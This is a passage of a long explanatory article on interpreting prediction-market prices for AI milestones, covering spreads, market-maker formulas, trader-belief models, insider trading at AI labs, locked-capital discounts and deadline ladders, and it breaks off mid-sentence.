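On Anthropic's leading range, a fee at the 4% rate added 0.9 cents to either side, so a taker paid 69.2 cents for Yes or 38.2 cents for No. After the spread and the fee, a trader who put the probability anywhere between 61.8% and 69.2% could not expect to profit from buying either side. Traders who believed 63% or 69% would therefore have had no reason to move the displayed 65.5%.

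### How the last trade misleads

The price of the last trade is the easiest to find but the least reliable, since it may be days or weeks old. Kalshi lists a contract on whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2027. A website that tracks the exchanges listed it at 17% when traders were bidding 13 cents and asking 14. The 17% was probably the last trade, and it was certainly out of date, because anyone could have bought the contract for 14 cents. The midpoint was 13.5 cents, so the tracker's figure overstated the probability by about a quarter.

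The volume was $675. If the tracker counted each contract at its full $1 payout, as is usual, buyers had paid only about $100 in total. Trading was so light that two people could have made all the trades.

Even a recent last trade can be misleading. On Anthropic's leading range, a purchase at the 68.3-cent ask followed by a sale at the 62.7-cent bid would have lowered the probability implied by the last trade by 5.6 percentage points, even if neither quote had moved. It is better to use the midpoint when the spread is narrow, and both the bid and the ask when it is wide. If only a last trade is available, its date and the volume matter as much as the price.

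Reporters sometimes give a range across exchanges, which avoids false precision. The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* (December 2025) reported that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during 2026. These contracts pay on an announcement, so they also depend on what counts as an announcement under their rules.

### How Manifold sets a price

Manifold does not need a seller for every buyer. A program called an automated market maker trades with anyone at any time, at a price that it calculates from a pool of Yes and No contracts. Manifold's *Maniswap* explains the basic version. With *y* Yes contracts and *n* No contracts in the pool, the displayed probability is

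P = n/(y + n)

and every trade has to leave the product y × n unchanged.

Suppose the pool holds 3 Yes and 2 No contracts, so the product is 6 and the probability is 2/5, or 40%. Ann pays one dollar of play money for Yes. The program turns her dollar into one Yes and one No and adds both to the pool, which now holds 4 Yes and 3 No. This raises the product to 12, so the program takes out two Yes contracts to bring it back to 6 and gives them to Ann. The pool is left with 2 Yes and 3 No, and the probability is 3/5, or 60%. Ann has paid 50 cents per contract, halfway between the old price and the new one.

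One dollar moved the probability by 20 percentage points because the pool was so small. In a pool of 300 Yes and 200 No shares, a dollar would move it only from 40% to 40.2%, and moving it to 60% would take $100. Paying *m* dollars for Yes multiplies the odds in favour by ((*n* + *m*)/*n*)², where *n* is the number of No shares in the pool before the purchase. In the small pool, that is (3/2)² = 2.25, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into 3 to 2.

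Manifold has since refined the formula. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes-or-no questions created after 15 March 2022 hold constant a weighted geometric mean of the two quantities, with weights equal to the starting probability that the question's author chose. If the weight on Yes is *w*, the price works out as

P = w × n / (w × n + (1 − w) × y)

When the pool holds equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, the probability equals *w*. An author can therefore open a question at 10% with 100 contracts of each kind by setting *w* to 0.1. The older formula required nine Yes contracts for every No contract for the same opening price.

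An automated market maker always has a current price, so the displayed figure can't be an old trade that now falls outside the bid and ask. But the price changes only when someone trades. On an obscure question about AI in 2040, with a small liquidity pool and no trades for a month, it may reflect one person's opinion, or only how far that person could afford to push it.

### Whose belief is it?

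Traders disagree about how likely an event is, so even a clean midpoint on a busy exchange leaves it unclear whose probability the price represents. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, found that a price reveals less about traders' beliefs than most people assume, though exchanges like to describe a 20-cent price as the market's belief in a 20% chance.

Manski assumed that traders care only about their average gain, that each has a fixed budget, and that people with large budgets hold the same mix of beliefs as people with small ones. Such traders never hold back. Anyone who thinks the probability is above the price *p* puts the whole budget into Yes, and everyone else puts theirs into No. Let *s* be the share of the money that goes into Yes. Per dollar of all the money, it buys s/p Yes contracts, while the remaining money buys (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts.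 Contracts come in pairs, so the two quantities must be equal:

s/p = (1 − s)/(1 − p)

This is true only if s = p, so the price equals the share of traders who believe the probability is higher than the price. If the price is 20 cents, 20% of traders think the event has more than a 20% chance of happening, and the other 80% think it has less.

Many sets of beliefs fit that description. The average belief is lowest if the 20% of traders who bought Yes put the probability barely above 20% and the other 80% put it at zero, for an average of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. It is highest if the buyers of Yes are certain of the event and the rest put the probability barely below 20%, for an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. In general, for a price p, the average belief lies between p² and 2p − p².

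| Price | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% | 39 |
| 20 cents | 4% | 36% | 9 |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 80 cents | 64% | 96% | 1.5 |

Manski points out that the interval is narrowest near zero and a dollar, and concludes that extreme prices are the most informative. This is true in percentage points, but in proportional terms a five-cent price is the least informative in the table, and proportional uncertainty is often what matters for an early AI date.

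Manski's example was a deadline contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein was out of power by June 2003. In October 2002, traders paid 75 cents for it. Under Manski's assumptions, 75% of them gave that outcome more than a 75% chance, and their average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. If traders learned from the price and moved their estimates part of the way towards it, the price would not change, because each trader would stay on the same side of it and place the same bet.

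Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that hardly anyone bets like this. They gave traders logarithmic utility, meaning that halving one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* then buys the number of contracts *x* that maximises

q × ln(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × ln(y − xp)

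The first logarithm is for the trader's wealth if the event happens and the second for the wealth if it does not. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

x = y × (q − p) / (p(1 − p))

and a negative *x* means selling. Suppose that Ann has $1,000, believes 40% and sees a price of 30 cents. She buys 476 contracts for $143. One of Manski's traders in her place would spend the whole $1,000.

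Every contract that somebody buys, somebody else must sell, so all the *x* have to add up to zero. The divisor p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

sum of y × (q − p) = 0, so p = (sum of y × q) / (sum of y)

The price is the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. If Ann thinks the probability is 40%, Ben thinks it is 25%, and each has $1,000, the price settles at 32.5 cents.

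### The same beliefs, two prices

The two models give different prices in a case that resembles AI forecasting, where a few people expect a milestone soon and most do not. Suppose that traders with 90% of the money give an early arrival a 5% chance, while traders with the other 10% give it an 80% chance. In Manski's model the price is 10 cents, because 10% of the money belongs to traders who put the chance above 10%. With logarithmic utility the price is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5 cents. Neither price is close to the probability that either group assigns.

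The models differ more in how the price responds to a change:

| Situation | Price in Manski's model | Price with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the money believes 5%, 10% believes 80% | 10 cents | 12.5 cents |
| The optimists move from 80% to 99% | 10 cents | 14.4 cents |
| The sceptics move from 5% to 9% | 10 cents | 16.1 cents |
| The optimists' share of the money grows to 30% | 30 cents | 27.5 cents |

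If traders behave as Manski's model assumes, the sceptics could nearly double their estimate after an impressive demonstration without moving the price. The last row shows that, in either model, a few wealthy optimists joining the market can more than double the price even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price usually stayed within about one point of the average belief. Traders less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility pulled prices towards 50 cents, and more risk-averse traders pushed them towards zero or a dollar. The gap between price and average belief grew as beliefs spread out, and it was always largest under Manski's assumptions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called those assumptions the worst case for reading prices, although Manski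 had written that they might be "a best-case scenario".

They checked this against three sets of data. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush the likelier winner. Depending on the model, the average belief consistent with both figures is between 54% and 59%. In a free contest on American football, with about 1,320 players per game, prices on betting exchanges were close to the players' average probability but somewhat more extreme, which suggests that traders were cautious. In a consumer survey about the stock market, beliefs were far more scattered, and the logarithmic model or one that assumes slightly more caution fitted best.

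This evidence favours Wolfers and Zitzewitz for ordinary events, though in all three cases the people who reported beliefs were not the people whose money set the price. It is weaker for AI milestones. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable near zero or a dollar and when beliefs vary widely, and a contract on an early AI date often has both problems. People with small accounts may also behave more like Manski's traders. A programmer with a good salary and $50 on Kalshi has little reason to hold back most of the $50, since losing it all would barely reduce her wealth.

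Since nobody knows whether the error for a given AI contract is upward or downward, the midpoint remains the sensible single estimate. It can be read as roughly the average belief of the traders, weighted by their money. A price of 10 cents does not show that informed people agree on 10%, because even a perfectly accurate average does not show whether they agree. Manski proposed asking people for their probabilities directly, which shows the spread of opinion as well as its centre.

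Weighting traders' views by money may be an advantage. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that traders with good records grow richer over time, which would give better forecasters more influence on the price. For a milestone in the 2030s, though, this selection has barely begun, and the money comes from people who were right about other subjects, such as elections or football, or who already had money.

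### Traders who know a laboratory's plans

A small group can also move prices because it knows more. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which found that about 3% of them brought most of the new information into prices. It identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information.

A few hundred employees at an AI company may know a launch date that thousands of outsiders are betting on. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). Good guesses or rumours could also explain those bets.

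OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not disclose the trades. The same report describes an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on events at OpenAI. In the 40 hours before the company launched its web browser, 13 new accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. That is hard to attribute to chance, although anyone who searches thousands of past bets for lucky clusters will find some innocent ones.

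The evidence about AI releases at Google is thinner. US prosecutors have charged a software engineer who traded as "AlphaRaccoon" with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The charges concern data on Google searches, and Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that the engineer has asked the court to dismiss them. Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch its Gemini 3.0 model.

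Insiders are useful to someone who only wants a forecast, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the exchanges have courted them for that reason. But the price may be slow to reflect what they know. Suppose, in the logarithmic model, that a contract costs 20 cents and an insider with 5% of the money learns that the event is certain. The price rises only to 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20 = 24 cents, unless other traders notice the purchases and follow. The insider would prefer that they didn't, and can buy in small amounts to keep the price low.

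The threat of insiders also makes other traders wary. A trader with a standing offer to sell "OpenAI announces AGI this year" at 14 cents risks selling to an employee who has seen the draft press release. Sellers can protect themselves by asking for more or withdrawing the offer, so the spread can widen just when an announcement may be near.

A sudden price jump deserves more weight when someone could already know the answer. A rise from 15 to 40 cents in the week before a model's expected release may well reflect a leak, and a reader without better information should probably move their own estimate most of the way to the new price. The same rise in a contract on AI research ability in 2032 is more likely to come from public news or a wealthy new trader, since there is no launch date to leak. If the contract is thinly traded, the order book and volume may show which.

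## Correcting the price of a contract that pays years from now

For months in 2025, traders on Polymarket could pay about 96 cents for a contract that paid a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return that year. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) attributes the 4-cent discount to the wait for payment rather than to a 4% chance that he would return. A trader who put $1,000 into No at that price would make about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on the exchange for most of a year. Short-term US government debt paid about the same, so even someone certain of the outcome had little reason to pay more than 96 cents.

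The missing four cents are a locked-capital discount, which compensates traders for money they cannot use until the contract pays. The discount grows with the wait, so it can distort the price of a contract on an AI milestone in the 2030s far more than it distorted this one.

### Price as a discounted probability

Gebele and Matthes model the price *P* of a contract as

P = q × D

where *q* is the probability that the contract pays and *D* is the discount factor, the amount traders would pay today for a certain dollar at settlement. If traders require a return of *r* per year and have to wait *t* years, then

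D = 1/(1 + r)^t

At 4% a year, *D* is 0.96 for a wait of one year, 0.85 for four years and 0.70 for nine.

The required return includes lost interest, and traders may also want compensation for being unable to use their cash and for the risk that the exchange fails or rules wrongly on the outcome. The wait lasts until the exchange pays winners, which may be some time after the event.

Under the model, prices drift even without news. At 4% a year, a contract that is certain to pay in four years would rise from 85 cents to 96 over the next three years. On a chart, that rise would look like growing confidence, even though nobody had changed their mind.

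### Estimating the discount from near-certain contracts

A price of 96 cents could reflect a discount, some doubt about the outcome, or both. Gebele and Matthes separated the two by looking for contracts that traders were almost certain would pay out, because the price of such a contract is roughly *D*.

The sample was drawn from every question that Polymarket had listed by the end of 2025. It included those that ran for at least two weeks, attracted some trading and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, but excluded those whose price later reversed sharply. The remaining questions included whether the Earth is flat, whether US inflation would reach 8.1% in 2025, and whether the United States would default on its debt by 2027. Investors in default insurance put the risk of a US default at roughly 0.15% a year.

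For each length of wait, Gebele and Matthes took the highest prices, which should belong to the contracts with the least remaining doubt, and calculated the annual return a buyer would earn. Using the lowest return at each length of wait gave a mean annual rate of 3.06%. Using the 0.1 and 0.5 percentiles, which are less sensitive to a single odd price, gave mean rates of 4.36% and 6.89%.

The rate varied with the time left until settlement. It was high in the last days, when a discount of a fraction of a cent amounts to a large annual return. For longer waits, it fell until about 20 days before settlement, then rose to a peak at around eight months. Rates were higher in Polymarket's early years than after late 2024.

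### How much the correction improved the forecasts

Gebele and Matthes then checked whether the discount explains why near-certain contracts look too cheap when settlement is far off. They used 154,298 daily prices of at least 90 cents, from 4,273 questions, and compared each price with what the contract eventually paid. Before any correction, each additional year of waiting went with a price about 6.1 cents further below the payout. Dividing the prices by *D* reduced that figure:

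| Estimate used for *D* | Mean annual rate | Underpricing per year of waiting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.1 cents | |
| Lowest return | 3.06% | 3.2 cents | 48% |
| 0.1 percentile | 4.36% | 2.4 cents | 60% |
| 0.5 percentile | 6.89% | 0.8 cents | 88% |

Gebele and Matthes also estimated *D* from one group of events and applied it to another. The reductions were slightly larger, between 56% and 93%, so the result did not depend on estimating and testing *D* on the same events.

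The 88% probably overstates the support for the theory. Any real doubt about the outcome lowers a price and so raises the estimated rate, as Gebele and Matthes acknowledge, and the 0.5 percentile includes more contracts whose outcomes were in some doubt. Dropping questions whose price later reversed is another weakness. It removes contracts that looked nearly certain and then failed, which makes the surviving high prices look too low even if no trader demands compensation for waiting. More of those failures would occur over long waits, so dropping them could create part of the pattern that the discount is supposed to explain.

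The correction improved forecasting accuracy only slightly. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. For contracts more than 180 days from settlement, the correction lowered the score from 0.1070 to 0.1063, or 0.6%, and the improvement was at most 0.8% for any time to settlement. Much of a Brier score comes from uncertainty that no correction can remove. For example, a forecaster who gives 90% to events that happen 90% of the time still scores 0.09. The correction reduced calibration error, which measures only the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, by 1% for contracts less than a month from settlement and by 20% for those more than 180 days away.

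Gebele and Matthes also note that the midpoints they used may be stale in thin trading, especially for distant events, and that they measured the actual time to settlement, while traders could only guess how long they would have to wait. Their longest category starts at 180 days, so applying these rates to an AI milestone contract that settles in 2035 is an extrapolation.

### Why Yes and No cannot both be discounted

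Dividing by *D* works for one side of a question but not for both. With a *D* of 0.96, the No price of 96 cents in the Jesus contract becomes a probability of 100% and the Yes price of four cents becomes 4.2%, which add up to 104.2%.

Yes and No cannot both sell at a discount, because Polymarket exchanges one of each for a dollar at any time. A discount on No therefore means a premium on Yes. The people who bought Yes at four cents paid that premium and received no compensation for waiting. Gebele and Matthes suggest that less sophisticated traders may keep buying long shots at such prices.

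The premium can arise even among sensible people like Ann and Ben. The kitchen-test contract for the end of 2029 pays in three years and costs 30 cents for Yes and 70 for No. Ann values Yes at 40 cents, and her 30 cents would grow to only 33.7 cents in a savings account at 4%, so she still buys. Ben values No at 75 cents, but his 70 cents would grow to 78.7 cents in the same account, so he stays out. With fewer people like Ben betting against the robot, the price of Yes stays higher than it otherwise would.

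### The range of probabilities behind a price

The same comparison gives a range for any price. Buying Yes at a price of *P* offers no gain if q × D is at most *P*. Buying No costs 1 − P and offers no gain if (1 − q) × D is at most 1 − P. Solving both conditions for *q* gives

1 − (1 − P)/D ≤ q ≤ P/D

Suppose that a contract costs 20 cents, settles in four years and earns no interest, and that traders can make 4% a year elsewhere. Then *D* is 0.855. The lower limit is 1 − 0.80/0.855, or about 6%, and the upper limit is 0.20/0.855, or about 23%. A trader whose probability estimate falls between these limits has no reason to buy either side.

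Before rounding, the range is 17 percentage points wide at every price, apart from those where it runs into 0% or 100%, because 17% is what money earns in four years at 4%. The price does affect how far the range extends in each direction:

| Price of Yes | One year | Four years | Nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 1% to 5% | 0% to 6% | 0% to 7% |
| 20 cents | 17% to 21% | 6% to 23% | 0% to 28% |
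| 50 cents | 48% to 52% | 42% to 58% | 29% to 71% |
| 80 cents | 79% to 83% | 77% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| 95 cents | 95% to 99% | 94% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

For the 20-cent contract with four years to run, the range extends almost 14 points below the price but little more than 3 above it. For the 80-cent contract, the reverse is true. Taking these prices at face value therefore tends to overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones. The favourite-longshot bias produces the same pattern for reasons unrelated to waiting, so the pattern alone does not show that locked capital is the cause.

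Even traders who are certain that an event will not happen within four years would pay no more than 85.5 cents for No, so Yes could stay at 14.5 cents when nobody expects the event to happen in that time.

The calculation assumes that traders care only about their average gain, all require the same return, and hold the contract until it settles. It also leaves out fees and the spread, which widen the range. The range depends heavily on the rate chosen. For the 20-cent contract, it would be 10% to 23% at the lowest mean rate that Gebele and Matthes found (3.06%) and 0% to 26% at the highest (6.89%).

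When traders disagree, some will believe probabilities outside the range, and their bets set the price. Traders whose beliefs fall inside the range stay out, so the price doesn't reflect those beliefs, and the range doesn't show where within it they lie. For the Jesus contract they are plainly at the bottom, but for a contract on a robot cooking dinner nobody can be as sure.

### Sets of outcomes that release money early

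Polymarket reduces the discount on some questions with several outcomes, only one of which can happen. Suppose a question has the outcomes A, B and C, and a trader holds No on A and No on B. At least one of the two contracts must pay, and both pay if C happens. The exchange can therefore pay the trader one dollar immediately and replace the two contracts with a Yes on C, so that only the money in the new contract stays locked up.

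With *n* outcomes, a trader who holds No on all but one of them can recover n − 2 dollars in this way. If those outcomes are all very unlikely, the average price of their No contracts is about

1 − (1 − D)/(n − 1)

With eight outcomes and a *D* of 0.96, that is 99.4 cents instead of 96. Gebele and Matthes found, as predicted, that near-certain contracts on Polymarket cost closer to a dollar where this conversion was possible, and closer still where the question had more outcomes.

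This is a reason to prefer questions about the year in which an AI milestone arrives. If each year is a separate outcome and the exchange allows conversion, the price of an unlikely year should need much less correction than the same price on a single deadline contract. Conversion does not work for deadline contracts on the same milestone, because a robot that passes in 2028 makes the contracts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 all pay.

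### A simulated market with and without interest

Exchanges can also reduce the discount by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested this in a simulation because too few long-running contracts had settled since the exchanges began paying interest.

Maresca first derived a theoretical prediction by extending a 2012 model by the economist Werner Antweiler in which bets on each side tie up different amounts. Near a price of 20 cents, a two-cent error offers a much higher return to buyers of Yes than to buyers of No. Paying 18 cents for a Yes contract worth 20 returns 11.1%, while paying 80 cents for a No contract worth 82 returns 2.5%. Over two years, only the first return beats a savings account paying 4% a year, so traders correct prices that are too low but not prices that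 are too high. Maresca's version of the model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents for an event with a true probability of 5% and two years to settlement.

The traders in the simulation were copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. Each session had ten of them, five instructed to tolerate high risk and five medium risk. Each trader started with $10,000 and privately saw the results of 200 random draws, each with the same chance of success as the event. After ten rounds of trading, they could invest their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca ran 400 sessions in four versions, with the event either four days or two years away and contracts that either earned interest or did not. The event's true probability was always 5% or 95%.

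| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points to the average error, compared with the model's prediction of about 6. Interest removed about 83% of that increase. The gap between the price and the agents' own average estimate grew by almost as much as the error, which supports the theory that the agents could see the price was off but did not think correcting it was worth their money. The last row shows that interest increased participation far more than it improved accuracy.

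The small effect on accuracy is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about real exchanges. Maresca left out agents with low risk tolerance because they rarely traded in trial runs, even though the problem comes from people who don't trade. The effect also depends on how the price is measured. With the midpoint instead of the last trade, the longer wait added 0.4 points to the final error, too little to distinguish from chance.

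Data from real traders suggest a larger distortion. A 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, cited by Maresca, examined more than 500,000 trades on the exchange Intrade and found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents when settlement was more than 100 days away. Causes other than the wait may explain some of that error. The formula's limits are best treated as the furthest that waiting alone could plausibly move a price, with the typical error somewhere inside them.

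### What Kalshi and Polymarket pay

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at 4.05% a year. As of early December 2026, it pays 3.50% on both cash and contracts to customers in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250. The rules don't exclude any subjects, so contracts on AI appear to qualify.

Polymarket pays 4.00% a year, but only on questions it selects. Its list in March 2026 had 13 entries, including the 2028 presidential election, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and whether Xi Jinping would leave office before 2027. None concerned AI. A Polymarket contract on a distant AI milestone therefore probably needs the full correction, unless the company has since added it to the list.

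Gebele and Matthes note that Polymarket's selective payments could make the problem worse for contracts that don't receive them. The reward applies to both Yes and No contracts, so a trader can hold one of each on an eligible question and earn 4% on a dollar with no risk from the outcome. That trader may then demand a higher return before tying up money in a question without a reward, such as one about AI. Gebele and Matthes have not yet seen this effect clearly in the data.

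Both exchanges pay interest on a contract's current market value, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each and the price then halves. The trader has spent $500 but earns interest on only $250.

To allow for interest, a reader can set *r* to the return that traders could earn elsewhere minus the rate the exchange pays. For a Kalshi customer who would otherwise hold government debt at 4%, the difference is half a percentage point. This fits Gebele and Matthes's finding that near-certain contracts were priced closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket for most waiting times. They caution that the exchanges also differ in their customers, fees and rules, so interest may not fully explain the gap.

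### A contract on OpenAI and AGI

Kalshi has a contract that pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has attained AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page in a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the contract, listed it at 44% in April 2026, about 3.7 years before the deadline. The price may have moved a long way since then, but it serves to show how much depends on interest:

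| Return available elsewhere | Interest on the contract | Range for a price of 44 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 35% to 51% |
| 4% | 3.5% | 43% to 45% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 29% to 56% |

The first row applies to a customer outside the United States or one with a small balance. The last row applies to traders who would otherwise buy stocks and expect their long-run average return of about 10%. It somewhat overstates the discount for locked-up capital, because part of that 10% compensates for the risk of owning stocks.

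The upper limits are also a little too high, because the two sides do not wait equally long. Buyers of Yes could collect soon after an OpenAI announcement of AGI in, say, April 2028, but buyers of No cannot collect until the end of 2029. If buyers of Yes wait two years on average, the upper limit in the first row falls from 51% to 48%. Buyers of Yes might also discount a dollar that arrives only after AGI, if they expect money to matter less by then.

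For American customers who compare Kalshi with a savings account, the correction is at most about a percentage point in either direction. The bid-ask spread on a thinly traded AI contract can easily be larger than that, so they can use the midpoint without correcting it. The same 44-cent price on an exchange that paid no interest would be better reported as "between 35% and 50%".

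## Turning contracts with different deadlines into a distribution over dates

A contract with a single deadline gives one point on a distribution over dates. Exchanges often list the same event with several deadlines, and the prices in such a deadline ladder give several points. Fan and colleagues report that Polymarket listed 63 deadlines between 11 January and 31 December 2026 for a US strike on Iran. Converting a ladder into a distribution takes little more than subtraction and division, though the prices may need a small adjustment first.

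### From prices to yearly probabilities

Suppose a second exchange lists four contracts on the kitchen test, each for a pass by the end of a different year. In December 2026 their midpoints are 12 cents for 2027, 30 cents for 2028, 28 cents for 2029 and 45 cents for 2030.

The prices for 2028 and 2029 are in the wrong order, since a contract with a later deadline cannot be worth less than one with an earlier deadline. A trader could buy Yes on 2029 for 28 cents and No on 2028 for 70 cents, for a total of 98 cents. If a robot passes by the end of 2028, the Yes contract pays a dollar. If no robot passes by then, the No contract pays a dollar, and the Yes contract also pays a dollar if a robot passes during 2029.

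Traders usually remove such gaps quickly. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of the daily ladders they examined. On an AI ladder the gap may last longer, because traders could wait two years for a two-cent profit, and the bid-ask spread could easily exceed it.

Isotonic regression corrects out-of-order prices by finding the series that never falls and has the smallest sum of squared differences from the original prices. To calculate it, a reader goes through the deadlines in order and, wherever a price is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the price before the pair, the average has to include that price too. In this ladder, 30 and 28 both become 29.

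| End of | Price | Repaired probability | Probability for that year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12 cents | 12% | 12% | 12/100 = 12.0% |
| 2028 | 30 cents | 29% | 17% | 17/88 = 19.3% |
| 2029 | 28 cents | 29% | 0% | 0/71 = 0% |
| 2030 | 45 cents | 45% | 16% | 16/71 = 22.5% |
| Later or never | | | 55% | |

Subtracting each repaired probability from the next gives the probability for each year. The hazard is the probability that a robot passes in a given year if none has passed before. It equals the year's probability divided by the probability that the test is still open when the year begins. The hazard is higher for 2030 than for 2028, although 2030 has the lower probability, because the test is less likely to still be open at the start of 2030.

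The zero for 2029 is a by-product of the averaging and should not be reported as a belief that robots will make no progress that year. If the bid and ask were 26 and 34 cents for the 2028 deadline, and 24 and 32 cents for the 2029 deadline, cumulative probabilities of 27% and 31% would fit both spreads. They would give 15% for 2028 itself and 4% for 2029. It is safer to report a combined 17% for the two years.

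For a date between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that the hazard stays constant from one deadline to the next. If *S* is the probability that the event has not happened yet, and a date lies a fraction *f* of the way from deadline *a* to deadline *b*, then

S = S(a) × (S(b)/S(a))^f

With a constant hazard, the probability of no pass by the middle of 2028 is 0.88 × (0.71/0.88)^0.5 = 0.79, so the probability of a pass by then is 21%. A straight line between 12% and 29% gives almost the same result, 20.5%. The two methods differ more when the probability rises steeply. If it rises from 10% to 90% between two deadlines, a constant hazard gives 70% at the midpoint and a straight line gives 50%.

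### What lies beyond the last deadline

The four prices leave a 55% probability that no robot passes by the end of 2030, so the median date is later than that, but the prices don't determine how much later. If the hazard after 2030 were 13.9% a year, the constant rate that would produce 45% over the four years, the median date would be in August 2031. At 3% a year, it would be in early 2034. If robotics stalled for good, the probability would never reach 50% and there would be no median date. The prices are equally consistent with all three scenarios, so a published median for this ladder would mostly reflect its author's assumption about the 2030s.

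The probability reaches 25% in late September 2028, so "one chance in four by autumn 2028" and "45% by the end of 2030" are both fair summaries of the distribution.

Some readers rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, often without noticing that this treats the last deadline as the latest possible date. Dividing each probability by 45% gives 27% for the end of 2027, 64% for 2028 and 2029, and 100% for 2030, with a median in early August 2028. That median assumes a robot passes by 2030 and does not account for the 55% chance that none does.

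Misreading "by 2028" as "during 2028" gives a probability of 29% instead of 17%. The error usually grows with later deadlines, and for 2030 the same mistake gives 45% instead of 16%.

Prices for overlapping deadlines cannot be added together, though when the prices are low, the sum can still look like a valid probability. Kalshi has a ladder of contracts on when the Clay Mathematics Institute will next award a Millennium Prize, which pays $1 million for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* listed the chance of an award at 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. The first four prices add up to 87%, but the listed chance of an award before 2030 was 38%.

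In these titles "before 2030" means by the end of 2029, so the last year that counts is one earlier than the year in the title. With that adjustment, the ladder gives:

| Period | Probability | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| June to December 2026 | 3% | 5% |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 23% |
| 2029 | 5% | 7% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 7% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 42% | |

This ladder does have a median date, because its prices pass 50% before the last deadline. Assuming a constant hazard between deadlines puts the median in October 2032, and drawing a straight line between the prices puts it at the end of that year. But the prices fit any median between the end of 2029 and the end of 2034, because no contract has a deadline between those dates.

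The hazard column also shows that the implied hazard more than doubles in 2028 and then falls by two thirds, a pattern that is hard to see in the prices themselves (3, 13, 33, 38 and 58). Traders may have expected something particular that year, or one of the prices may have been out of date. The bids and asks would help to show which.

### How a price falls when nothing happens

The price of a contract with a deadline should fall as time passes without the event, even if nobody changes their mind about how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents with a year left and the hazard is constant. The probability that the year passes without the event is 70%. With a constant hazard, each half of the year has the same probability of passing without the event, so that probability is the square root of 0.70, or about 0.837. If the first six months pass without the event, the contract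 is then worth 1 − 0.837, or about 16 cents.

In general, if the price is *p* with a time *T* left, the price with a shorter time *u* left and no news is

1 − (1 − p)^(u/T)

| Price with 12 months left | 9 months left | 6 months left | 3 months left | 1 month left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 30 cents | 23.5 | 16.3 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| 80 cents | 70.1 | 55.3 | 33.1 | 12.6 |

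If the hazard stays constant as the deadline approaches, a low price falls almost in a straight line, whereas a high one falls slowly at first and steeply near the end. If the 30-cent contract trades at 16 cents six months later, it still implies a hazard of 30% a year, so the drop doesn't mean that confidence in the milestone has nearly halved. If the contract still cost 30 cents after six months, the implied hazard would have risen to 51% a year.

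The prices of contracts with later deadlines fall more slowly. At the same hazard, a contract with two years left costs 51 cents, and after six months without the milestone being reached it costs 41 cents. To tell whether opinion has changed, a reader should therefore compare hazards or look at the contract with the most distant deadline.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, uses a no-news price as a baseline for detecting insider trading, since a price that holds steady or rises when it should be falling may reflect leaked information. The formula is

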